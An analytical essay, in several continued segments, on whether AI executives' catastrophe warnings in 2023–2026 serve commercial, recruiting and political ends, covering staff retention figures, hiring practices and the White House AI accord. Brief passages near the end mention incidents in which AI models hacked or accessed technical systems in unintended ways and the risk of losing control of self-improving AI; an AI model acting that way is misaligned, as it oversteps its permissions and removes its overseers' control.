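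Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which its defenders have always called more efficient than democracy, and said he opposed both for the same reason. He considered letting an AI drive a car or design a drug a different matter. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, also distinguishes governing people from doing their work, though she thinks the industry finds the two increasingly hard to separate.

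The distinction answers the headline about free will, but it doesn't cover everything Amodei has said. In a 2024 essay, he raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. This role is closer to governing than to driving a car, even if the AI takes its values from people.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Suleyman also competes with OpenAI and Meta, so he was not neutral.

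Amodei's complaint suggests asking a company that promises human control which decisions its products leave to people that a rival's products don't. That is a fair test, and it applies to Anthropic too. Amodei wrote that AI building its own successors may need limits, but didn't say what those limits should be. Meanwhile, his company's share-sale filing advertised that each Claude model speeds up work on the next.

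The timing of Wang's post invites suspicion, because he wrote it while reflecting on an Anthropic breakthrough in mathematics and within days of Anthropic's stock market debut. But OpenAI was interested in the subject before then, and had launched a blog about it in August. Dean Ball, who leads the team behind the blog, wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that its aim was to work out how a free society could preserve individual rights and agency. He told Axios that the view he opposes is "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety.

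### What investors and customers did

Serazio and Altman both assert that fear helps sell AI, but neither offers sales figures, and nobody appears to have measured the effect. Measuring it would be difficult because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities and dangers at the same time. A bank that wanted the model afterwards may have wanted it for its abilities rather than because of the warnings.

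The clearest share price movements were at other companies. In late March 2026, Fortune reported on a leaked draft in which Anthropic warned that Mythos posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and other security companies fell by several percent the next day. Investors evidently took the warning seriously enough to sell, presumably because they thought AI might replace some of what these companies do. This shows that a warning can move valuations, but it doesn't show that this one raised Anthropic's valuation.

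Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, and by September bankers were discussing figures near $2 trillion. Revenue growth would explain much of that increase even if nobody at Anthropic had ever mentioned danger. The company's annualised revenue had already risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by the day before it announced Mythos Preview.

There is better evidence that the warning got customers' attention. That April, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to discuss the model. Axios reported that the National Security Agency was using it, although the Pentagon, to which the agency belongs, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If the report is correct, the agency found the model useful enough to use despite a bitter political dispute. But the agency could test the model itself,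 so it didn't need a frightening announcement to persuade it.

Warnings can also cost a company sales. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to withdraw both. They were unavailable until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic apologised to its customers. The government may have acted on its own assessment of the models, but Anthropic had spent two months telling officials how dangerous its technology was and had reason to expect that they would believe it.

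The stock market has provided little evidence since. Anthropic's shares fell below their first-day price on 25 November, the day of the argument about free will, but a share price can move on any given day for many reasons. Mills mentions the fall as part of a rocky debut and doesn't attribute it to the argument.

An investor should treat the claim that fear sells AI as a plausible guess. A company could test it by showing two groups of potential customers the same evidence of a model's abilities, adding a warning for one group, and comparing how much each group would pay.

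### Signs that a statement is aimed at a competitor

A statement about AI in general, such as an estimate of the chance of extinction, would be just as true if the speaker worked elsewhere. If the danger seems to disappear when the speaker's own company is in charge, the speaker is probably comparing companies. Altman described this pattern in Anthropic's publicity with his bomb-shelter joke, and Musk followed it himself when he compared Grok with ChatGPT.

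It also helps to look at what the speaker wants done. Huang, Zuckerberg and Amodei each proposed remedies that would hurt their competitors more than their own companies. A proposal that would clearly hurt the speaker's company deserves more trust, and so does one that independent experts support for their own reasons.

The timing of a statement is weaker evidence of a competitive motive than inconsistency is. Altman criticised Anthropic just after it announced an impressive model, but he was being interviewed when that model was being widely discussed. If an executive calls a danger grave when announcing their own product but dismisses the same danger as marketing when a rival announces one, commercial interest probably explains the difference.

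A statement with all these signs can still be true. Suppose that before April 2026 you thought there was a 30% chance that some company had a model as good at hacking as Anthropic later described. Suppose also that Anthropic would have made its announcement whether or not it had such a model. Then the announcement is no evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 30%. It would be a reason to lower your estimate only if you thought a company was more likely to make such a claim when it was false than when it was true, which is a much stronger accusation than self-interest.

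After that, you need evidence from someone who doesn't profit from the answer. The British institute's tests should have raised the 30% estimate a lot, regardless of why Anthropic spoke. Firefox needed its 271 repairs even if Altman was entirely right about the marketing.

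## Judging what warnings do to hiring and retention

A leader's warning may also influence job candidates, not only customers. Few researchers and engineers know how to train a frontier model, and AI companies compete to hire them. If a warning attracts even a few of these people, it could be worth more to the company than advertising.

### Who a warning attracts and who it repels

Some people who hear that AI might kill everyone will want to work on preventing that, and will decide that a leading AI company is the best place to do it. Evan Hubinger, for example, agreed with Jacob Coxon about the danger and stayed at Anthropic to work on alignment.

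The same warning can make the work seem historic, even to people who aren't especially afraid. In July 2025, when Meta was offering AI researchers very large sums, Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann said that the best case at Meta was making money, while at Anthropic it was affecting the future of humanity.

Others will conclude that nobody should build the technology. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

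These effects can leave the number of applications unchanged and still change who applies. Suppose 300 qualified people would apply to a lab that never mentioned extinction. A warning attracts another 60 who want to reduce the risk and 40 who want to take part in something historic, but drives away 100 of the original 300. The lab still gets 300 applications, but it has lost the people most likely to tell it to stop. If something like this happens, the race argument's acceptance by most of a lab's staff is weak evidence for it, because people who reject it tend not to apply.

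### How OpenAI and Anthropic first recruited

Elon Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's response to it made many of the founders' emails public, so OpenAI's first hiring plans are unusually well documented. In May 2015, Sam Altman told Musk that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first. A month later, he proposed starting with seven to ten people and making safety "a first-class requirement". He wanted to pay the staff a competitive salary plus shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built.

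The fear of Google is much plainer in these emails than in what OpenAI told the public. Its launch announcement that December didn't name Google and warned only that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly". Musk had suggested writing one version for the general public and a more detailed one for recruiting. OpenAI also promised to share its research, which appealed to academics. In January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", but that they could stop later.

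Altman wanted to use pay as well as the mission to keep OpenAI's staff. On launch day, he told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone massive counteroffers, and asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought they were all motivated by the mission, but wanted to show that OpenAI would look after them. Two months later, Musk told his colleagues to pay whatever it took, because it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to tax filings.

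Some recruits turned down more money elsewhere. Wojciech Zaremba, another founder, told Wired that he had refused offers of two or three times his market value. So fear of Google helped OpenAI hire in at least two ways. It gave some researchers a reason to join, and it made Musk willing to pay them.

A group who had left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives founded Anthropic in 2021. When they announced their first $124 million in funding that May, they called the company an "AI safety and research company" and promised reliable, steerable systems. The lead investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent years funding research on extinction risks. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, recommended that engineers consider working there.

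Dario Amodei didn't give his p(doom) estimate of 10% to 25% until October 2023, so Anthropic's earliest staff joined without it. They probably already took the danger seriously, since many came from circles where people had discussed it for years. But several founders had led the work on GPT-3, the most capable language model of its day, so an engineer who only wanted to build the next one also had a good reason to join.

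### Asking candidates about money

By 2026 Anthropic was worried about attracting the wrong people. Axios reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons. Every candidate goes through a culture interview. One candidate recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned AI for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue. A poster on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, said they had answered that they wouldn't be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

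Candidates can easily give an insincere answer to such a question. They can now read the question in the press and prepare for it, and Fortune (2026) reports that some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get hired. The interview will therefore mostly screen out people who are honest or unprepared.

Lower pay would be a better test, because people who care only about money are less willing to accept it. Anthropic had something like this in 2025, when Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to his staff. OODA Loop reports his reason, that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and his claim that employees stayed anyway. But those employees kept shares in a company that investors had valued at $61.5 billion that March, and by October 2026 some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Employees who turned down Meta may well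 have ended up richer for it, whether they stayed for the mission or as an investment.

### Retention and accepted offers

The most quoted figures on staff come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and promotes its own database of workers to them. SignalFire (2025) used public LinkedIn profiles to calculate what share of its recruits each lab still had after two years. Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

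Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*. The company had only 85 staff at the start of 2023, Pasricha reports in *Pro Weekly*. Fortune (2025) described the rate as covering people hired over the previous two years, but they couldn't all have stayed for two years yet.

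Anthropic's 80% retention rate probably describes about 100 people. If two more of them had quit, Anthropic would have tied with DeepMind. It would have taken 13 more departures to bring Anthropic down to OpenAI's rate, so that gap is more likely to be real. DeepMind may also have kept some people by contract, since labs were using strict noncompete agreements. California courts won't enforce these, but British courts can, and DeepMind is headquartered in London.

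The eight-to-one ratio also partly reflects the companies' sizes. OpenAI had 375 staff in February 2023, over four times as many as Anthropic. If everyone at both companies had been equally likely to switch, more than four people would have gone to Anthropic for each one who went to OpenAI. By late 2023, when OpenAI had 770 staff and Anthropic had 300, the expected ratio was about 2.6. SignalFire's note on its methods doesn't mention adjusting for size. If it didn't adjust, a person at OpenAI was perhaps two or three times as likely to switch as a person at Anthropic, which is still a clear preference for Anthropic.

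Anthropic also has high offer acceptance rates. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) reports that candidates accept 88% of its offers for technical jobs and 95% of its offers for sales and other commercial jobs. The article gives most of the credit to the company's mission. But SignalFire wrote it with Nick Lewis, who led recruiting for Anthropic's commercial jobs, and a recruiter is unlikely to say publicly that people join for the shares.

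An acceptance rate also leaves out people the warnings deterred from applying and people Anthropic rejected in the culture interview. If fear of catastrophe were the main attraction, you might expect technical staff to accept more often than salespeople, though technical staff also have more rival offers. Lewis talks about guiding humanity "through AI's most critical transition" and never mentions extinction. That language appeals to people who want to make history, and it would attract many who have no p(doom).

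### The newest figures on moves between labs

Better data appeared in August 2026. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki left out managers, executives and salespeople, so its figures more closely reflect the people labs compete to hire.

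| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

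Anthropic's ratio of 22 hires per departure is partly a result of its fast growth. At that ratio, a company whose staff grows by 152% in a year must lose about 7 people for every 100 it started with. The same calculation gives about 21 for OpenAI. These estimates are rough because they combine average growth rates since 2022 with hiring ratios for 2025, but Anthropic does seem to lose a far smaller share of its staff.

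Many of Anthropic's staff, however, have hardly had time to leave. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the company grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026. At a steady rate, the staff would have doubled roughly every eight months, so about half would have joined since January. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports a similar estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky, who puts the median time at the company at about nine months. The 80% who stayed in SignalFire's figures would make up less than 2% of the staff today.

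Where people went after leaving DeepMind is more informative than how many left. More went to the company whose leaders warn most about catastrophe than to any other, but nearly as many went to Meta, whose leaders play down the danger. Researchers who moved to Meta probably weren't motivated by fear of superintelligence.

The explanations that five current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan don't involve such fear either. They mentioned cash-heavy offers, frustration about Google's position in the race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Some long-serving researchers had joined to do open-ended science and ended up building products. In 2025 DeepMind had also made it harder to publish, with a six-month embargo on some papers. In August 2026 its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also left to found a start-up, and Demis Hassabis said he would hand over the daily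 running of the lab and become its chairman.

### Experiments on mission and pay

None of these figures can separate the effect of a company's message from the effects of everything else about the company. Economists have done this for simpler jobs by advertising the same work with and without a social purpose.

For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano hired people for short jobs through two online marketplaces. She told a random selection of them about the employer's social responsibility. Those people asked for less pay than the others, and the difference was largest among the best performers.

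Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real company for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They offered data-entry work at either $11 or $15 an hour, and told some job seekers that the company did work for charities helping disadvantaged children. That message raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as the extra $4 an hour did. It also attracted people who worked faster and made fewer mistakes. The message and the higher wage worked better together than their separate effects would predict, which suggests OpenAI was sensible to offer its first recruits both.

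The finding that a mission was worth $4 on top of $11 doesn't show that it is worth 36% of an AI researcher's salary. The workers were choosing a few hours or weeks of routine work, while a researcher may be choosing between offers worth fortunes. More importantly, nobody in these experiments heard that the work might kill them. A high p(doom) has an obvious potential to put people off that a message about helping children lacks.

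Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) is closer to the case of AI researchers. Stern compared the different job offers each young biologist had received, so that differences in ability couldn't distort the result. Companies that let their scientists publish tended to offer lower pay. Highly trained people will evidently give up some money for work they value. DeepMind's new limits on publishing may therefore have done it more harm than its managers expected.

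Survey evidence also suggests that the purpose of the work can put AI specialists off. In 2020 Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of CSET asked 160 AI specialists in the United States about work funded by the Department of Defense. Interesting research and access to special resources were among the main attractions, and discomfort about how the military would use the work was a leading reason to refuse. Frontier labs offer similar attractions, and some people are uncomfortable with their purpose too.

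### Departures over safety

People who join a company because of its warnings will judge it by whether it acts on them. For example, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on superintelligence alignment, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic within two weeks. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

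The fourteen people who left were a small share of a company with well over 1,000 employees, but they were about half of those whose job was to work on the problem. Their departures may therefore have changed what the company heard from its own staff much more than they changed its size.

The reasons people give publicly for leaving can be hard to interpret. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also moved to Anthropic that August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. He said OpenAI's leaders had supported such research. About six months later, he left Anthropic for a start-up. He may have been sincere, but recording him in a database as a safety researcher fleeing OpenAI would oversimplify his move.

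Anthropic has had fewer such resignations. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards against misuse, left in February 2026, planning to study poetry. In a public letter, he said that "the world is in peril" from several crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to act on one's values, both at Anthropic and elsewhere, but he didn't accuse the company of anything specific. His letter is evidence of pressure at Anthropic, but not of how anyone responded to it.

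Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff grasp the stakes better than OpenAI's is more useful, because he had worked at both companies. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pressing on. If he's right, Anthropic's warnings have attracted people who believe them and who work hard on the dangerous technology for that reason. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and nearly all his experience was at OpenAI.

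He also used a warning to try to persuade researchers to leave the labs. According to Nolan, he urged them to think about what the next few years would feel like and asked whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

Paul Christiano went in the opposite direction. He had left OpenAI in 2021 and later served as a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, yet he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. That same month, he put the risk of losing control of AI within three years at 15%. Researchers who respect him may take his move as a sign that they could do some good at OpenAI. But he oversees the company rather than working on its models, so an engineer who followed him there would have a very different job. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether any engineers have followed him.

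### Pay, products and computing power

Anthropic's pay would make it an attractive employer even if nobody there had ever mentioned extinction. The French-language report *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* calculates from the company's share-sale filing that staff cost about $322,000 each in the third quarter of 2026, nearly two thirds of it in shares. IBTimes UK reports that outstanding share options were worth $98.2 billion in June, after subtracting what holders would have to pay to use them. Shared equally among 5,300 people, that would be $18.5 million each, although early and former employees surely hold most of it.

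Anthropic's rivals also pay heavily. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI has given retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new staff receive their shares sooner. But in 2026, OpenAI and Google couldn't easily match the prospect of joining Anthropic just before its shares went on sale. Someone who received $1 million in Anthropic shares in February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, would have held about $4 million at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, ignoring any dilution.

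Engineers also like to work on products they use, and SignalFire noted in 2025 that Claude was becoming a favourite among software developers. It also pointed to Anthropic's flexible working and the freedom it gave researchers. Anthropic now puts great effort into recruiting. SignalFire (2026) estimates that recruiting and human resources make up 9.2% of staff at six leading AI labs, a higher share than at the large technology companies.

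Computing power can matter more than money to a researcher who is already wealthy. Love, Mascarenhas and Metz report in *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* that Google moved computing power from a project of Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, to a team in London shortly before he left for OpenAI in June 2026. In Leike's case, computing power and safety concerns overlap as explanations for leaving, because he needed computing power to do safety research.

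Warnings probably help Anthropic most in hiring and keeping the small number of people who work on safety or nearly did. In August 2026, Fortune found Anthropic advertising more than 500 jobs, of which about 90 were in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Only some of those 60 can have been in alignment. For everyone else, the company's shares and Claude's success are enough to explain the hiring and retention figures.

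### Data that would settle it

The labs could learn much more from records they already have. A recruiter usually knows which other offers a candidate is considering. Anthropic could ask candidates with equally good offers from OpenAI or Meta what they think of the risk before they decide, then check whether the worried ones choose Anthropic more often.

An experiment would be more convincing. A company could add a frank paragraph about the risk of catastrophe to half its job offers, chosen at random. It would need about 1,200 offers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 88% to 84%. Anthropic added more than 4,300 people in 21 months, so it could make that many offers within about a year. Including the paragraph in invitations to apply would be better still, because the company could also see who never applies.

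Coxon's thread provides a cruder test. If applications to Anthropic fell more than applications to OpenAI that autumn, the warning probably put people off, although the approaching share sale encouraged people to apply. The SignalFire and Zeki figures all predate the thread, so they don't show how anyone reacted to Hubinger's 10%.

The share sale is another test. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. IBTimes UK reports that certain staff could transfer up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, and a further 35% after the company published its results for 2026. If departures jump after each date, the shares were keeping people there. Departures among safety researchers will be harder to interpret, because someone who no longer needs a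 salary might leave to do safety work at a charity.

### Questions for an employer with a high p(doom)

Someone considering a job at such a company should ask how the job would affect the risk. A leader who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe ought to be able to explain whether and how the team lowers it. "We need to be at the frontier" doesn't explain this, because it is about the company as a whole and could justify any hire. It also helps to ask who would otherwise get the job. If the next candidate is nearly as good, neither taking the job nor refusing it on principle changes much.

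Candidates for a safety job can ask how much computing power the team received last quarter and how much it had been promised. Leike's team was publicly promised 20% and still ran short. Candidates for any technical job can ask when someone last delayed a model or stopped a training run over safety, who made the decision, and whether someone at their level could have started the discussion.

Candidates should also ask when their shares vest and whether the company can take them back from someone who criticises it. Kokotajlo learned the answer only as he was leaving. A candidate can ask to see the agreement that departing staff sign and to talk to someone who resigned over safety. An employer may have ordinary legal reasons for refusing both requests, but the candidate may then hear only from people who stayed.

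A candidate could just as usefully put Anthropic's interview question to the company, asking what evidence would make it abandon its AI work and let its shares become worthless, and whether its leaders have written the answer down.

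## Judging whether warnings change public opinion and law

A warning can also matter to people who will never work for an AI company or buy its shares, if it changes what they want from government or what governments do. Three checks help in judging whether it has. The change has to come after the warning, officials or voters should cite the warning when they explain their decisions or views, and no other event from around that time should explain the change equally well.

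When a politician quotes an AI executive's warning, that is weak evidence that the warning changed the politician's view. Politicians like to quote people who agree with them, so a senator who already wanted to regulate AI would quote a worried chief executive.

### The warnings of 2023

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Extinction barely came up in the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 blog remark about the greatest threat to humanity but suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply.

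Two weeks later, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which warned of extinction. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, also signed it.

The White House responded to the warnings in July 2023 by securing voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test their models before release. In October President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Congress never created an agency to license AI models, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

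The timing only partly supports the idea that the warnings caused this. The White House had already called in the chief executives on 4 May, before the hearing and the statement, when ChatGPT was five months old and governments were asking what to do about it. Biden had other influences too. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI had added to the president's worries.

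The best evidence that the warnings influenced policy comes from Britain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, and on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, he announced an international summit on AI safety. He quoted the whole statement in an October speech about his plans, though he told people not to lose sleep over the risk. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also founded the institute that later tested Claude Mythos Preview.

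His government had put £100 million into a task force on advanced AI that April, so it was already interested in AI before the statement came out. The warnings probably do more to explain the summit's focus on catastrophe than Britain's wish to lead on AI.

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, also quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech that September. But the statement came too late to have produced most of the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and committees of the European Parliament backed rules for large general-purpose models on 11 May 2023, before Altman testified.

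TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that general-purpose models like GPT-3 shouldn't automatically count as high-risk, a label that would have brought heavy obligations. The text that Parliament approved that month didn't classify them that way. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so the result can't be credited to OpenAI alone. Still, OpenAI's private lobbying is more likely to have changed the AI Act than the public warnings of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Eight days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he retracted the statement within days.

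### What people at the labs asked for in 2026

Amodei's requests grew over the year. In June, Anthropic released a legislative proposal alongside his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 he had favoured laws that only made companies disclose their tests and incidents, because nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that the risks "are clearly here" now.

He modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. A qualified outside tester would examine every AI model above some threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers and with protections against political favouritism.

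On 28 July more than 1,200 people at the leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Most were staff, but *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

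By 12 September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

He also explained why he hadn't supported the pause that others called for in 2023. He said the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones, and compared slowing down to study them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His answer is reasonable, but it is also convenient for his company, which was well behind OpenAI in 2023 and roughly level with it in 2026.

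Altman agreed within a day and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Musk's proposal would not restrict what Amodei mainly feared, AI building its own successors, because that happens inside the companies.

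### Trump's rejection and the White House accord

Trump initially rejected the warnings. On 14 September he posted that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them (Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). His adviser David Sacks told the companies to go ahead and pace themselves, and doubted that their motives were "purely altruistic" (The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*). The suspicion that warnings are a business strategy therefore had a political effect, because officials could use it as a reason not to act on them.

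The warnings also made Amodei a target. Later that month, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. The adviser named Amodei among the builders of the network behind effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with charity, and accused it of creating "the AI-doom pipeline". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) also reports that officials had earlier advised against a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

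Fifteen days after the "hoax" post, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for all AI. The table compares the accord's terms with what Amodei had asked for.

| Amodei's essay, 12 September | The accord, 29 September |
|---|---|
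| Outside evaluators with permanent access like an employee's | An independent outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings to establish standards |
| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Nothing |
| Governments require all frontier companies to admit evaluators | Voluntary, though it "may make sense" to write the steps into law later |

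The companies also promised internal controls, a team to check them, and an independent committee of directors to oversee both. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and nobody has specified who picks the auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start".

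On 3 December the White House added deadlines. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a softer commitment for the directors' committees, which "will aim" to meet by the end of January. In the new year, a legislator's aide can check whether each company names its auditor and whether the auditor publishes anything.

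In November Amodei asked for more than he had before. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei also rejected the view of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, saying that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. But his own 25% estimate was a fixed probability of this kind, stated without conditions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good choices can make the risk very small.

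### Separating the warnings from the break-ins

The accord came soon after the September warnings and shares some of their content. But the Hugging Face break-in happened earlier, in July, and other companies disclosed their own incidents over the following weeks. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to these safety failures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the companies' promise that their models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed.

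The Hugging Face break-in may have prompted both the warnings and the accord. Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons for writing the September essay, and the July statement came out while the industry was still reacting to the news. If the break-in led Amodei to warn and also led Trump to act, the accord would have followed the warning even if Trump had never heard the warning.

The accord's terms give some indication of whether the break-ins or Amodei influenced Trump more. Someone worried about break-ins would want controls, monitoring and audits. Someone persuaded by Amodei would also want to limit how fast AI builds better AI. The accord includes plenty of controls, monitoring and audits but no such limit, which suggests that the break-ins mattered more.

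The break-in alone can't explain the timing. It was already public knowledge when Trump called the danger a hoax, and it hadn't changed by the end of the month. In between, the calls for a slowdown had made the subject front-page news. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* also describes the plan for a federal AI task force, which Trump first announced in September, as a response to calls for safeguards.

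Trump also had an electoral reason to associate himself publicly with a safety agreement, whatever he thought about extinction. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press article published by CityNews, called AI a political liability for him before the November midterms, but the worries it listed were data centres, jobs and children's education.

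The terms were easy for the companies to accept, since Anthropic and OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier to admit outside evaluators, which goes further than hiring an auditor. Most likely, the incidents made some response necessary, the warnings and the election made it come sooner, and the companies agreed to terms they already found acceptable. If so, the warnings did affect the timing of the response but had little effect on its content.

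Their effect on Congress is harder to see. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reports that members of both parties support an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require that people be able to turn off any model or agent. The supporter it quotes, Ted Lieu, had already signed the extinction statement in 2023, so he didn't need persuading in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Trump's ally Steve Bannon, on the right, called for federal action, but the House was in recess until November.

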